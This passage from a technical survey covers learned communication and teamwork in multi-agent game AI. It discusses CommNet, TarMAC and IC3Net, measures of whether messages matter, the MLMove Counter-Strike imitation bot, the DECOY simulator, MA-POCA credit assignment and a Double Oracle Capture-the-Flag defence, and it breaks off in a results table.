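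Communicating can also hurt a team. When ten StarCraft units had to find one hidden enemy, CommNet agents succeeded in 9.2% of games, compared with 18.0% for silent agents with the same shared reward. The CommNet agents tended to gather in one place and search from there instead of splitting up to cover more ground. IC3Net agents succeeded in 64.2% of games, although their results varied widely between runs. In a battle where staying together was a good plan, CommNet and IC3Net agents both won about 88% of games.

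*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) simulated Among Us, a very different game in which a crew must identify hidden impostors, and also found that longer discussions did not improve the crew's results. Crews did better when their discussions led to successful ejections.

Attention and gating can work together. In the predator game with ten predators on a 20-by-20 grid, IC3Net took 52.4 steps on average. Das and colleagues cut this to 41.7 by replacing IC3Net's averaging with TarMAC's attention, and to 35.6 by also letting agents exchange messages twice before each action.

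### No published test in a shooter

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which agents learned a message code in a first-person shooter, including ViZDoom (the research version of Doom), Quake III and Counter-Strike. Li and colleagues describe deathmatch as the popular ViZDoom mode for multi-agent work, and deathmatch players usually have no teammates to inform.

Nguyen, Zhekov and Tomilin have built a suitable test environment in *COMRAD*, a set of cooperative Doom scenarios with generated maps. Agents must take different roles, time their actions together and find their way. They tested seven multi-agent learning methods and found the scenarios hard for methods that use centralised training. Adding a message channel to such scenarios would provide the missing comparison.

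Some related evidence comes from outside shooters. In *Two Body Problem*, Jain (2019) found benefits from both messages and watching a partner in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. *Pow-Wow* (2020) trained one team with communication and one without in the bomb-placing game Pommerman, then played each against the same scripted opponent. The communicating team did significantly better over 50 matches, partly because sharing the location of the first enemy seen led both players to attack the same one.

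The researchers suggest that the advantage also came from practice, because communication gave the agents more two-against-one fights to finish during training. Some of the advantage might therefore have remained if the researchers had cut the channel after training.

### How to tell whether messages matter

Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two conditions for communication. *Positive signalling* means that an agent's messages depend on what it has seen or is about to do. *Positive listening* means that messages change what the receiver does. They found that agents can signal even when no other agent listens.

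Researchers trained pairs of agents on small games in which both agents saw the table of rewards, exchanged messages and then acted. The messages predicted the senders' actions, with a score of about 0.20 on a measure of statistical dependence. The researchers then trained new pairs, but replaced their messages with random ones before delivery. The senders' original messages still scored about 0.20, even though the receivers never saw them.

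This happened because the network computed each agent's action and message from the same internal features, so the two were related by accident. With separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to about 0.03. Researchers who only list which messages accompany which situations could mistake such an accident for a language.

To test for listening, a researcher can hold the receiver's observation $o$ fixed, substitute different messages $m$ and see how the probabilities of its actions $a$ change. Lowe and colleagues call the resulting measure the *causal influence of communication*. For one situation, it is the information that the message gives about the action:

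$$\sum_{m}\sum_{a} p(m)\, p(a \mid o, m)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o, m)}{p(a \mid o)}.$$

Suppose a scout is equally likely to send "A" or "B", and its partner goes to site A 90% of the time after "A" and 10% of the time after "B". The influence is about 0.53 bits. The influence would be zero if the partner went to each site half the time after either message.

The calculation has to measure a message's effect in each situation separately before averaging. On receiving the message "thief went left", a player in one corridor might go left and a player in another might go right. If a researcher pooled the two cases, the message would seem to have no effect.

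Cutting the channel is an imperfect test of whether messages contain useful information. A network that has always received messages may perform worse when they all become zero because it has never received such an input, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Scrambling avoids the unfamiliar input by giving the receiver real messages from other moments, although these may still mislead it. Retraining a team without the channel also avoids the unfamiliar input, but the *Pow-Wow* result shows that this changes the team's training experience as well as the information it receives.

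In the example of the flag carrier in the corridor, a convincing study would show that a teammate's messages vary with where it saw the thief, that swapping "left" for "right" changes the carrier's route, and that scrambling the messages makes the team win less often. Any one of these results could have another explanation.

### Bandwidth and the difficulty of finding a code

A callout that names one of Mirage's 23 areas needs less than five bits. On TarMAC's hardest traffic map, messages containing one number worked almost as well as messages containing 64. A second exchange of messages before each action helped much more, raising success from 84.6% to 97.1%. *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reviews methods that penalise agents for sending more information than the task needs.

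Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, tested whether a narrow channel limits learned codes. One simulated robot knew which of four targets was correct, and its partner had to act on this information. Every channel carried exactly two bits per decision, enough to name one of the four targets. They compared a sender that used a code written by the researchers with one that had to learn its own, with 25 training runs for each.

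When a drone guided a ground vehicle, teams succeeded 98% of the time with the learned sender, almost as often as with the engineered one. When two robot arms had to move a shared bar, teams succeeded 94% of the time with the engineered sender, 56% with the learned one and 49% without messages. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. When two humanoid robots held an object by fixed handles, all teams succeeded nearly every time because each robot could feel where the other was going.

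Two bits were clearly enough for the arms, so the hard part was discovering the code. When Chauhan and Bera started the learned team with a receiver that already understood the engineered code, the team's success rose to 86%. RIAL, which learns messages by trial and error, reached 69% on the same task. That was better than silence and better than the 56% of their main channel, which trained messages with gradients as DIAL does. Training messages with gradients therefore does not always work better than trial and error.

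One remedy, used in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, is to reward agents for signalling and listening during training, so that each has a reason to start before the other has learned the code. In the drone test, Chauhan and Bera found that this method did slightly worse than their own channel. Another option is to specify the messages by hand. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) compares engineered messages with learned ones and notes that learned codes tend to need a lot of experience and break easily.

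### Delay

In TarMAC, a message sent at one step reaches teammates at the next. At the Quake agents' rate of fifteen steps a second, the delay would be 67 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a flag carrier is choosing a corridor but could matter in a duel. An IC3Net agent also sets the gate that controls whether it transmits one step ahead, before it sees the latest image.

Repeated exchanges would be a bigger drawback in a real shooter than in these tests, because the game keeps running while agents exchange messages. The traffic simulation paused while the cars exchanged messages twice. Das and colleagues varied the size of messages and the number of exchanges, but did not test how much delayed messages reduce success.

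### Private codes

Agents that learn a code together may be unable to communicate with other agents. In the drone task, Chauhan and Bera paired senders and receivers from different training runs. Success fell from 98% with the original partner to 14% with a new partner, which was worse than the 24% achieved by a scripted vehicle that received no messages.

Even with the best table Chauhan and Bera could construct for translating symbols between the codes, at least 77% of the loss remained. The receivers had evidently learned to depend on other habits of their partners as well as which symbol stood for which target.

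This is a serious problem for ad hoc team play. CommNet, TarMAC, IC3Net and the best version of DIAL all use one network for every agent, so each agent's teammates are copies of itself that use the same code. Training with many different partners might produce a common code, but a person joining the team would still not understand it. Spoken commands avoid this problem because their meaning is fixed before training starts.

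### Interception by opponents

The prey's silence shows that agents can learn to withhold a message that would help an enemy. TarMAC alone cannot do this because its attention weights are never exactly zero. In the example, even the irrelevant message received 9%. Das and colleagues warn that an opponent on the channel would always receive something, so they added IC3Net's gate for competitive games.

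However, the prey had nothing to gain from talking. A Capture the Flag team has a harder choice, because the same message can help a teammate and warn an opponent. The risk also depends on whether opponents know the code. If DeepMind's agents had trained with a channel, they would probably have developed one code for everybody, because their teams were constantly reshuffled. Opponents would then understand any message they overheard, unless the team had also agreed on a secret, like the shared coin in the bombsite game.

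## Models trained on recordings of professional Counter-Strike

Professional Counter-Strike players already share a vocabulary and have years of practice. A model that imitates them doesn't need to invent a communication code or learn from rare rewards, because every recorded moment shows what a professional did next. MLMove, the bot that Durst and colleagues trained this way, is the most thoroughly documented attempt to learn teamwork from recordings.

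### From match recordings to training data

Pearce and Zhu's 2022 imitation bot came first. It controlled one player using screen images, so each bot needed its own graphics processor. Durst and colleagues point out that it learned and played in a mode people use to practise basic mechanics, where players don't need to coordinate. Its results are therefore not evidence about teamwork.

The ESTA recordings cover full professional matches, but they log the game only every half second. A player running at full speed covers 125 units in that time, about four times the width of their body. Half-second intervals are short enough for estimating who will win a round, but too long for a model that picks a direction eight times a second.

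Durst and colleagues built their own dataset, CSKnow, from 1,156 hours of professional play on the map Dust II from April 2021 to November 2022. They kept only the moments after a bomb plant when both teams still had someone alive. This left 123 hours of play from about 17,000 rounds and 2,292 players, sampled sixteen times a second.

These moments resemble a practice mode called Retakes, in which each round starts with the bomb already counting down from 40 seconds. Up to three Terrorists defend the bomb, and up to four Counter-Terrorists attack, trying to reach and defuse it. In the version Durst and colleagues used, all players had the same type of weapon and no grenades.

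Retakes is a convenient test of movement, but it leaves out some of the hardest team decisions, such as which site to attack, when to attack it and what to buy.

### How MLMove picks a direction

The model takes ten *tokens* as input, one per player. Each token is a list of numbers that encodes the player's position, team and whether they are alive, along with the bomb's site and the time left. It also includes information about recent events, such as how long ago the player was hurt.

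The network is a small transformer. Its attention layers let each player's token draw on the tokens of all other living players, much as TarMAC's receivers weight incoming messages. For each player it then outputs a probability for every possible movement command. There are sixteen directions, three speeds and a choice of jumping or not, plus standing still:

$$16 \times 3 \times 2 + 1 = 97.$$

Training makes the professionals' actual commands more probable. If $m_{i,t}$ is the command that player $i$ used at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the input, the loss is the average of

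$$-\log P(m_{i,t} \mid s_t).$$

A command adds 0.69 to this loss if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 2.3 if the model gave it 10%. The logs don't record movement commands, so Durst and colleagues inferred them from each player's position and velocity. The model also predicts the commands for 125 and 250 milliseconds later, which helps it produce smooth movement.

The model never plays the game during training and receives no reward. Training took an hour and a half on one graphics card. In a match, the model chooses movements for all ten players every 125 milliseconds. Each update takes eight milliseconds on a single processor core, which a commercial game server could handle.

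Hand-written rules do the aiming and shooting. *Efficiently Imitating Human Movement in Counter-Strike*, Durst's (2024) doctoral dissertation, describes how these rules also include some teamwork. The bots on each team share a map of where enemies might be. A bot can aim at a spot where a teammate saw an enemy within the last second, and the bots favour dangerous spots that nobody on the team has checked recently. Some of the coordination a spectator sees therefore comes from the programmers.

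### How closely the bots moved like professionals

Durst and colleagues compared MLMove with two other bots, RuleMove and GameBot. A skilled player spent several months writing RuleMove's movement rules. RuleMove uses the same aiming and shooting rules as MLMove, so differences between the two come from movement. GameBot is the bot that shipped with the game.

Fifteen people, from complete beginners to players with the highest rank, watched videos of eight rounds. They saw each round in four versions, one with the original professionals and one with each bot, without being told which was which. They ranked the versions by how well the movement matched what they expected of humans. The researchers combined the resulting 120 rankings using TrueSkill, a rating system similar to Elo.

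The ratings imply that a viewer would rank MLMove as more human than RuleMove 74% of the time and GameBot 95% of the time. A viewer would rank MLMove as more human than the real professionals only 11% of the time, so viewers could usually tell the difference.

The viewers watched from above and could see through walls, and the median video lasted 17 seconds. This is a good way to judge how a team positions itself, but it is less suited to judging whether a bot would be a frustrating teammate, since that might depend on what each player knew at the time.

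The researchers also ran each bot five times through 1,430 rounds that began from recorded Retakes situations. They compared the resulting heat maps with those from human play using the *earth mover's distance*. This measure treats the maps as piles of earth and gives the least work needed to reshape one into the other, so identical maps have a distance of zero.

| Distance from human play | MLMove | RuleMove | GameBot |
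|---|---|---|---|
| Where players spent their time | 8.2 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| Where players stood when they made kills | 6.7 | 15.4 | 16.4 |
| How long players lived | 4.9 | 7.8 | 1.1 |
| Shots per kill | 2.1 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The rows measure different things, so numbers can be compared only within a row. MLMove's players kept close to walls and cover, while the other bots crossed open ground. But GameBot's lifetimes were the closest to those of human players, even though viewers rated it the least human, so a bot can match human players on one statistic without seeming human.

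It is also hard to judge how good a distance of 8.2 is, because Durst and colleagues did not report the distance between two samples of human rounds. Two such samples would differ somewhat by chance, and the distance between them would show how much room for improvement remains.

In a simpler test without combat, Durst had the model predict the next five seconds of player movement in a recorded situation six times, and kept the best prediction. The median error in final position was 186 units, or several body widths. Assuming that nobody moved gave a median error of 276 units, so the model had learned something about where players go.

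In every round of these tests, both teams used the same kind of bot, so the results do not measure playing strength or show whether MLMove would beat RuleMove.

### Counting flanks and spreads

Durst and colleagues measured teamwork using the names players give to parts of the map. Experts decided in advance which patterns to look for, unlike in DeepMind's clustering of Quake behaviour.

A flank counts when exactly two attackers are alive and are on different approaches to the bombsite at the same time, such as the doors and the upper tunnel at site B. Five combinations of approaches qualify. A spread counts when exactly three defenders are alive and occupy one of six combinations of positions, such as one on the site and two watching different approaches.

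Flanks and spreads are both common in professional play. Durst reports flanks in 47% of the test rounds that began with two attackers, and spreads in 45% of those that began with three defenders.

The researchers counted the rounds in which each combination appeared and measured how far each bot's count was from the human one.

| Median error in the count | Flanking | Spreading |
|---|---|---|
| MLMove | 27% | 13% |
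| RuleMove | 55% | 42% |
| GameBot | 58% | 87% |

If professionals used a certain flank in 100 rounds, a 27% error means the bots used it in 73 or 127. MLMove produced all eleven combinations, and for almost all of them its frequency was the closest to the human one.

But two players can be in flanking positions without coordinating. If attackers often take the doors and often take the tunnel, some pairs will take one each by chance, and a single moment in those positions is enough to count as a flank. The test also doesn't measure whether the two attackers fought at the same time, which is the purpose of a flank.

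Researchers could check this flank count by pairing one attacker's path with that of an attacker from another round that began the same way, then counting the flanks again. If these mixed pairs flanked just as often, the original count would reflect popular routes rather than teamwork.

MLMove was also tested with attention switched off, so that the network could not relate one player's token to another's. Its distance from human play rose from 8.2 to 10.3 for map occupancy and from 6.7 to 8.2 for kill locations, so relating players to each other helped. But this version was still much closer to human play than RuleMove, which scored 14.7 and 15.4, so most of MLMove's advantage on these measures came from learning where individual players go. Durst and colleagues did not publish this version's flanking and spreading counts, which would have been the most informative comparison.

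They did not count trades either. The evidence for trading is that expert viewers said they saw MLMove's players kill enemies who were busy fighting a teammate. Trading is a stricter sign of teamwork than two players standing in named areas, because the second player must be close enough to respond within a moment or two. Researchers could count how often a teammate killed the shooter within, say, three seconds of a death. They would also need to compare that count with chance, because a crowded fight produces quick revenge kills whether or not anyone planned them.

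### One model that sees everybody

MLMove uses one network to move both teams, and that network receives the exact position of all ten players, including enemies behind walls. It therefore avoids the problem that makes team play hard, which is coordinating when each player sees only part of the game. DeepMind's Quake agents did face this problem because each had to work from its own screen. In decision theory terms, MLMove is a central controller with the full state, trained to predict how professional players move.

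According to Durst, each player's token includes how long ago that player last saw an enemy and how long ago an enemy might have seen them, both capped at five seconds. It also includes how close the player's aim is to the nearest enemy. These features add information about visibility but don't hide any enemy's position from the network.

Durst allowed this deliberately. Professionals often know about an enemy they cannot see, because a teammate called out the position or they heard footsteps, and it would be hard to write rules for what each player knows. He argues that the model will not use the extra information to gain an inhuman advantage, because it is trained to imitate, not to win.

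That is right on average but can fail in a particular round. Let $k$ stand for what a professional knew in a recorded situation $s$. The model learns

$$P(m \mid s) = \sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(m \mid s, k),$$

which averages over everything the professional might have known. Suppose an enemy is behind a wall. In 60% of such moments, the player had heard a callout and moved to face the threat 90% of the time. In the other 40%, the player knew nothing and moved that way 20% of the time. The model learns to make the move with a probability of

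$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

In a match, the model will respond 62% of the time even when nobody on its team has seen or heard the enemy, three times as often as a professional would in the same situation. It will also respond too rarely when a teammate can plainly see the enemy, unless the visibility features distinguish the two cases.

Retraining MLMove without information about enemies that a team couldn't know about would show how much the model relies on it. Bots can work from more limited inputs. *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors* (Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues, 2025) describes bots trained by imitation for a two-against-two shooter. These bots sense the game through ray casts, which are lines traced outwards from the player to find what they hit.

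Even with full information, MLMove cannot coordinate players' simultaneous random choices, because the network gives each player a separate set of probabilities. Suppose two professionals always take different entrances, but each is equally likely to take either one. Separate draws would send both players to the same entrance half the time. The model can correct this 125 milliseconds later, when the positions are no longer symmetrical, so the effect on movement is probably small. It would matter more for a decision that players cannot reverse, such as when to step into the open.

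### Passivity, rechecking and bad timing

The expert viewers also noticed teamwork mistakes. Durst and colleagues report that MLMove's players were sometimes too aggressive when trading and too passive when a teammate attacked. The players also rechecked areas they had already cleared and jittered backwards and forwards.

The model has no memory of past positions, which probably explains why a bot rechecks a corner it looked into a few seconds ago. Durst gives the same explanation for the jitter, since several directions can look equally reasonable without a record of which way the bot was already going.

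Adding past positions made the bots worse, however. The map-occupancy distance rose from 8.2 to 11.8, and the lifetime distance rose from 4.9 to 7.7. Players usually keep doing what they were doing a moment earlier, so a model given past positions can predict most commands by repeating the last one. It then misses the rare moments when a player should change direction, which often come during combat.

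The passivity has a different source, which is that the training data came from full matches. In a full match, players who expect to lose a round may hide to keep their weapons for the next one, a tactic called *saving*. Saving is pointless in Retakes because the rounds are independent.

Durst and colleagues tried to separate play aimed at winning a round from play after players had stopped trying to win it. An expert labelled 323 rounds by hand, marking when players stopped trying. A program then gave every other round the label of the most similar hand-labelled one, and the model received the label as an input. In the Retakes tests, the researchers always set the label to show that players were trying to win.

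In 67 rounds that the researchers set aside for checking, the program's labels matched the expert's about 79% of the time. About one in six of the moments that the program labelled as trying to win were labelled as saving by the expert. The model therefore learned that players who are trying to win sometimes hide in a corner, and many of its players survived the full 40 seconds.

A larger network, with sixteen attention layers instead of four, reduced the problem. The distance for lifetimes fell from 4.9 to 2.4, but each decision took 19 milliseconds. The improvement suggests that the small model also missed some cues in the data, though the 2.4 figure has no error range.

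Durst also found timing mistakes when he played with the bots. If one attacker arrives a second late for a flank, the defenders may already have killed the other attacker. He expects a larger dataset to help, but he notes that the professionals did not always wait for each other either. A model that copies them can't easily distinguish a deliberate early attack from a mistake.

### Inferring the team from one player's screen

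MLMove takes the positions of all ten players as input. In *X-Ego*, Wang and colleagues worked on recovering those positions from a single player's video, which is closer to the problem a human player faces.

The X-Ego-CS dataset has 124 hours of synchronised first-person video from 45 Counter-Strike 2 matches on the map Mirage. This total counts each player's video separately, whereas CSKnow's 123 hours are match time. X-Ego-CS therefore covers only 1,011 rounds, about a seventeenth as many as CSKnow. Highly ranked players played the matches on FACEIT, a matchmaking platform. Matchmaking can put strangers on the same team, so these recordings may contain fewer rehearsed plays than tournament matches do.

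The method is a form of *contrastive learning*, which trains a network to give similar outputs for related inputs and different outputs for unrelated ones. A video encoder, a large network that other researchers had already trained, turns five seconds of one player's screen into a list of numbers. A small additional network converts this into a vector $\mathbf{u}$. For two clips $i$ and $j$, the method estimates the chance that they show teammates at the same moment of the same round:

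$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(t\,\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts $t$ and $b$. At the starting value $b = -3$, two unrelated vectors give a probability of about 5%, which reflects that most pairs of clips don't show teammates at the same moment. Training raises $p_{ij}$ for true pairs and lowers it for pairs that show opponents, different moments or different rounds.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a flash grenade that blinds several teammates at once. Their screens all turn white, so the network learns to give the images similar vectors. The researchers hope it also learns what this implies, for example that the team is bunched together and entering a bombsite.

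They then tested whether these vectors helped the model identify which of Mirage's named areas teammates and enemies were in. The table shows the percentage of the time the model got every area right, with and without contrastive training.

| Video encoder | Teammates, without | Teammates, with | Enemies, without | Enemies, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 16.89 | 18.13 | 13.47 | 14.60 |
| ViViT | 16.97 | 18.05 | 14.21 | 12.92 |
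| VideoMAE | 12.92 | 14.29 | 12.57 | 13.04 |
| SigLIP | 17.67 | 17.94 | 11.02 | 13.47 |

The average gain was about 1.0 percentage points for locating teammates and 0.7 for locating enemies, though one encoder got worse at locating enemies. SigLIP made a small gain for teammates, but its macro F1 score for them, which gives partial credit and counts each area equally, fell by 3.9 points.

These gains might be no larger than the variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues compared different settings in a separate test, which included a DINOv2 run with the same recommended values of $t$ and $b$. In that run, the model located teammates correctly in 17.01% of clips and enemies in 12.38%, 1.1 and 2.2 points below the figures in the table. Repeating each run several times would show whether the improvement is real.

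The network might also match teammates' clips without learning anything about tactics. If the rest of the on-screen display remained, clips from the same moment would show the same clock and score, even without the corner map. The videos were shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, which would make small text hard, though perhaps not impossible, to read.

Contrastive training helped most when the model had one or two players' views, and made the results slightly worse when it had all five. This would make sense if the training helps the model fill in missing information, since five views leave little about the team missing.

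Wang and colleagues describe the method as a kind of implicit communication, but players exchange no information at test time. The model has learned which views tend to occur together and uses this to guess what teammates might be seeing. Wang and colleagues leave connecting the method to an agent that acts for future work, so nobody yet knows whether a one-point improvement in locating teammates would change how well a team plays.

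### Larger recordings and the models built on them

EgoCS-400K covers professional matches on thirteen maps and has about forty times as many rounds as X-Ego-CS. Guo and colleagues aligned every video with the player's key presses, changes in view direction and in-game state. They divided the videos into clips of about four seconds and captioned them using a model that handles images and text. They used information from the match file to constrain the captions, but warn that errors remain.

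Unlike MLMove, a model trained on these recordings could learn how a player moves, aims and throws grenades based on what is on the screen. It could also use the ten synchronised views to learn how one player's choices relate to what teammates saw. But each caption describes only a few seconds of one player's view, so the captions don't label plans such as faking an attack on one site before moving to the other.

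Guo and colleagues designed the dataset for *world models*, which predict how a scene will change after given actions. They did not train a team policy. The multiplayer models that others have since trained on Counter-Strike recordings are also world models. *Khora*, from *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries* (2026), was trained on 412 hours of player views on Dust II. It receives the players' initial views and later actions, and predicts their positions and what they see.

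*WorldCast* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) runs a separate video generator for each player. The generators exchange estimates of where the players are, so that each can draw the others in the right place. This keeps the players' views consistent, and the system ran in real time with up to sixteen players. People or recordings still have to supply the controls, so the model has no part in decisions such as whether to flank.

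*Esports World Model Dataset* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as future work, combining such a model with policies learned from human play to control a person's teammates or opponents. As of December 2026, no published model appears to use these first-person recordings to control a whole Counter-Strike team.

### What the recordings leave out

The match logs behind CSKnow contain no speech between teammates, as Durst notes, and collecting more of these logs would not recover it. Features for recent shots, injuries and sightings partly substitute for it. Replaying a match can regenerate footsteps and gunfire, and Guo and colleagues kept the sound in their videos, but a replay can't regenerate what teammates said to each other.

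This matters most when the same positions could belong to different plans. Two attackers waiting at separate entrances might have agreed to go in together in three seconds, or one might be waiting for a teammate who has decided to save their weapons for the next round. The recorded positions are identical until somebody moves, so a model can learn how often each outcome occurs, but not the agreement that produced it.

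Timing is also slightly uncertain. A round trip between a player's computer and the server can take around 100 milliseconds, so each player sees a slightly different version of the match. A running player covers 25 units in that time, most of a body width. A replay might therefore show an enemy coming into view a little before or after the player saw them. This hardly affects a count of flanks but could matter in a study of reactions.

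The larger limitation is that recordings show which tactics professionals used, not what would have happened if they had used others. Suppose flanking had no effect at all, but teams flanked in 80 of every 100 rounds where they had more players alive and in 20 of every 100 where they had fewer. If they won 70% of the former and 30% of the latter, whatever they did, the win rate with flanking would be

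$$\frac{80 \times 0.7 + 20 \times 0.3}{100} = 62\%,$$

and the rate without it would be 38%. Flanking would look very valuable because teams used it when they were already ahead.

An analyst can use the logs to compare rounds with the same number of players, weapons and time left. But players also choose tactics because of what they heard or what they know about an opponent's habits, and the logs mostly don't record those reasons. If a team began to flank in every round, its opponents would start to expect it, so even a correct estimate of how well flanking worked in old matches could stop being accurate.

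MLMove also cannot show whether a different tactic would work, because it learned to predict professionals' movements and not what those movements achieved. To find out, researchers need a team to play the tactic against opponents who can respond, either in the full game or in a simplified simulator such as DECOY, which Wang and colleagues built.

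## Simplified simulators of the two games

DeepMind's Quake agents had to learn to interpret images and navigate a maze before they could benefit much from knowing where a teammate was. A simplified simulator removes the need for most of that early learning. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), for example, describes a four-player Capture the Flag on a flat grid. Players can stand still, move or fire a beam. Each sees only the nearby squares in front of it and whether the opposing team holds each flag.

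The simplified version of Capture the Flag keeps the hidden teammates and the two flags, but drops realistic images, the third dimension and fine aiming. Without fine aiming, the simulator needs another rule for who wins a fight. If that rule makes a risky attack too easy, training will favour that attack, and the trained team may fail in the real game.

### Counter-Strike on a network of waypoints

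In DECOY, Wang and colleagues let the agents decide how to move and used models fitted to professional matches to simulate the fighting. They covered the map Dust II with waypoints about 0.7 metres apart, linked in eight compass directions. One-way links let players drop off a ledge but not climb back up. At each waypoint, an agent picks a direction and moves to the next one.

Two neural networks, trained on the ESTA recordings, replace aiming and shooting. A hit predictor takes the positions, view angles, weapons and armour of one attacker and one possible victim, and estimates whether the attacker does any damage. With five players a side, there are $5 \times 5 \times 2 = 50$ pairs to check. When the hit predictor predicts a hit, a damage generator randomly draws the amount of damage and the body part hit.

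The random draw matters because damage varies from shot to shot. Suppose a rifle shot does 100 points of damage 30% of the time and 30 points otherwise. A network trained to predict a single number would predict roughly the average, $0.3 \times 100 + 0.7 \times 30 = 51$, so no single shot would kill a player at full health. Wang and colleagues saw predictions drift towards the average when they tried predicting damage directly.

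The hit predictor was right 90.8% of the time on matches it had not trained on. It caught 94.8% of the real hits, and 87.7% of the hits it predicted were real. These figures imply that about half the test cases were hits and that it wrongly predicted damage in about 13% of the rest. In a real round, most pairs of players do each other no damage at most moments, so false hits could add up. DECOY also checks whether the players can see each other, however. Players in DECOY do often die too early, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the models having no memory of earlier moments.

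With graphics switched off, DECOY runs at about 16 times normal speed. A 155-second round takes under ten seconds, so one copy could play about 9,000 rounds a day.

To test the simulator's realism, Wang and colleagues made simulated players follow the routes of professionals on Dust II. The team that won the original round also won the simulated one 91.0% of the time, though not always for the same reason. Deaths came an average of 12.8 seconds too early or too late, which is too imprecise for studying trades.

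The 91.0% figure also comes from routes that already reflect what happened in the real fights. A Terrorist who walked onto a bombsite because its defenders had just died will walk there in the replay too. The test therefore doesn't show how well DECOY would judge a strategy that no professional has tried.

DECOY leaves out grenades and money, and players plant or defuse the bomb automatically on reaching it. It calculates damage separately for each pair of players, so one defender can hit two attackers at the same moment. This could make flanking look less useful than it is.

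Wang and colleagues designed DECOY to work with standard learning methods, but they report no learned team policies. All their results on team play come from replays of human movement. One of the three authors, Chris McGroarty, works for the US Army Combat Capabilities Development Command, which also funded the project. The researchers hope to apply the approach to real tactical situations by turning scans of physical places into waypoint networks.

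### Credit for players who are already out

If a team learned Counter-Strike in a simulator, an attacker who died while drawing fire might have won the round for the team, but would no longer be playing when the reward arrived. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021) call this problem *posthumous credit assignment* in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Quake's players mostly avoid it because they respawn.

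Researchers usually keep a placeholder for the dead player in the training data until the round ends. The central critic must then learn to ignore placeholders, which slows training. Cohen and colleagues, who worked at the game-engine company Unity, instead gave the critic only the observations of the players still active. Their method, MA-POCA, uses attention layers, which accept any number of players. In its simplest form, the critic learns to predict

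$$y_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, V(\text{observations of the players active at } t+1),$$

where $V$ is its estimate of the team's future reward. Suppose an attacker's possible actions would lead to an average team reward of 0.4. The attacker dies distracting the defenders, and the critic now expects the four survivors to earn 0.7. Ignoring the small discount, the attacker's last action gets credit for the difference of 0.3. The comparison with the attacker's other options comes from COMA, the earlier method for dividing credit among teammates.

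In one test, five agents had to escape from a dungeon. One had to run into a dragon, which removed both from the game, so that a teammate could pick up the dragon's key and open the door. Agents that learned independently at first escaped about half the time, when one of them hit the dragon by accident, but they did worse as they learned to avoid it. COMA with placeholders eventually found the best strategy, but MA-POCA learned faster and its results varied less across ten training runs.

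Unity also used MA-POCA in DodgeBall, which Berges (2021) introduced in *ML-Agents plays DodgeBall*. DodgeBall is a shooter-like team game with elimination and Capture the Flag modes. Cohen and colleagues' four-task comparison did not include it, so their results don't show how much MA-POCA helps in a team shooter.

### Win rates that depend on the opponent

*Unreal-MAP* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of team games built on the Unreal game engine. In one, Flag Capture, teams of robots compete for a single flag, and the team that holds it longest wins. The robots cannot eliminate each other, so they defend the flag by keeping opponents away from its carrier.

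Hu and colleagues trained teams with several methods and tested them against one or two opposing teams trained with MAPPO. MAPPO and HAPPO use a central critic to improve each robot's policy. QPLEX, QTRAN and WQMIX combine the robots' individual values into a team value, as QMIX does. The table shows average win rates between 100,000 and 150,000 training matches.

| Method | Against one team | Against two teams |
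|---|---|---|
| QPLEX | 97% | 87% |
| QTRAN | 78% | 13% |
| HAPPO | 77% | 71% |
| WQMIX | 76% | 10% |
| MAPPO | 50% | 78% |

QTRAN and WQMIX looked as good as HAPPO against one opposing team, but not against two. The older QMIX won only 1% of matches against one team. When the opponents followed scripts instead, HAPPO generally did better than the value-based methods. A high win rate against one kind of opponent is therefore weak evidence that a team is good in general. These win rates also don't show how the robots divided the work.

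### Hiding parts of the map from defenders

In *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag*, Frost, Amir and Bopardikar (2026) looked for a defence that works against several kinds of attacker. In their game, players move between points on a graph. An attacker scores by getting close enough to a flag and doesn't have to carry it home. A defender who gets close enough to an attacker tags it, and both leave the game.

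All defenders follow the same fixed rule, such as taking the shortest path to the nearest attacker. Before the game, a central planner chooses which part of the map each defender can see, and the defender plays as if the rest did not exist.

For example, two defenders stand beside a flag, with attacker A approaching from the north and attacker B, slightly further away, from the south. Both defenders chase A because it is nearer, and B reaches the flag. If the planner hides the northern part of the map from one defender, that defender sees only B and chases it. The other still chases A, though both defenders follow the same rules.

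Hiding information helps here only because the defender follows a poor rule for using it. A defender with a better policy could see both attackers and still leave A to its teammate.

### The Double Oracle procedure

The attackers can respond to the defence by changing their rule. Frost and colleagues gave them three rules: head straight for the nearest flag, head for it while evading defenders, or plan a few steps ahead using the distances to flags and defenders. The defence has far more options, with an upper limit of $2^{400}$, or about $10^{120}$, combinations of views for two defenders on a map of 200 points.

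*Double Oracle* is a way to solve such a game without listing every option:

1. Start with a short list of options for each side. Here, the defence has only the full view, and the attackers have one randomly chosen rule.
2. Solve the game using only the options on the lists. The solution gives the probability with which each side should use each option.
3. Find each side's best reply to the other side's probabilities, searching all its options.
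4. Add these replies to the lists and repeat until neither side gains from a new option.

Finding the attackers' best reply is easy because they have only three rules. For the defence, Frost and colleagues trained a neural network to remove points from the defenders' views one at a time. After it finished, they simulated a game and penalised the network for each capture. Captures alone were too rare a signal early on, so they also rewarded the network for views that brought defenders close to attackers, and gradually reduced this reward to zero.

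The smallest test had one defender, one attacker and one flag on a grid of 12 points. The table shows the captures per game for some of the views the procedure tried.

| Defender's view | Evasive attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Whole map | 1 | 1 |
| View 1 | 0 | 1 |
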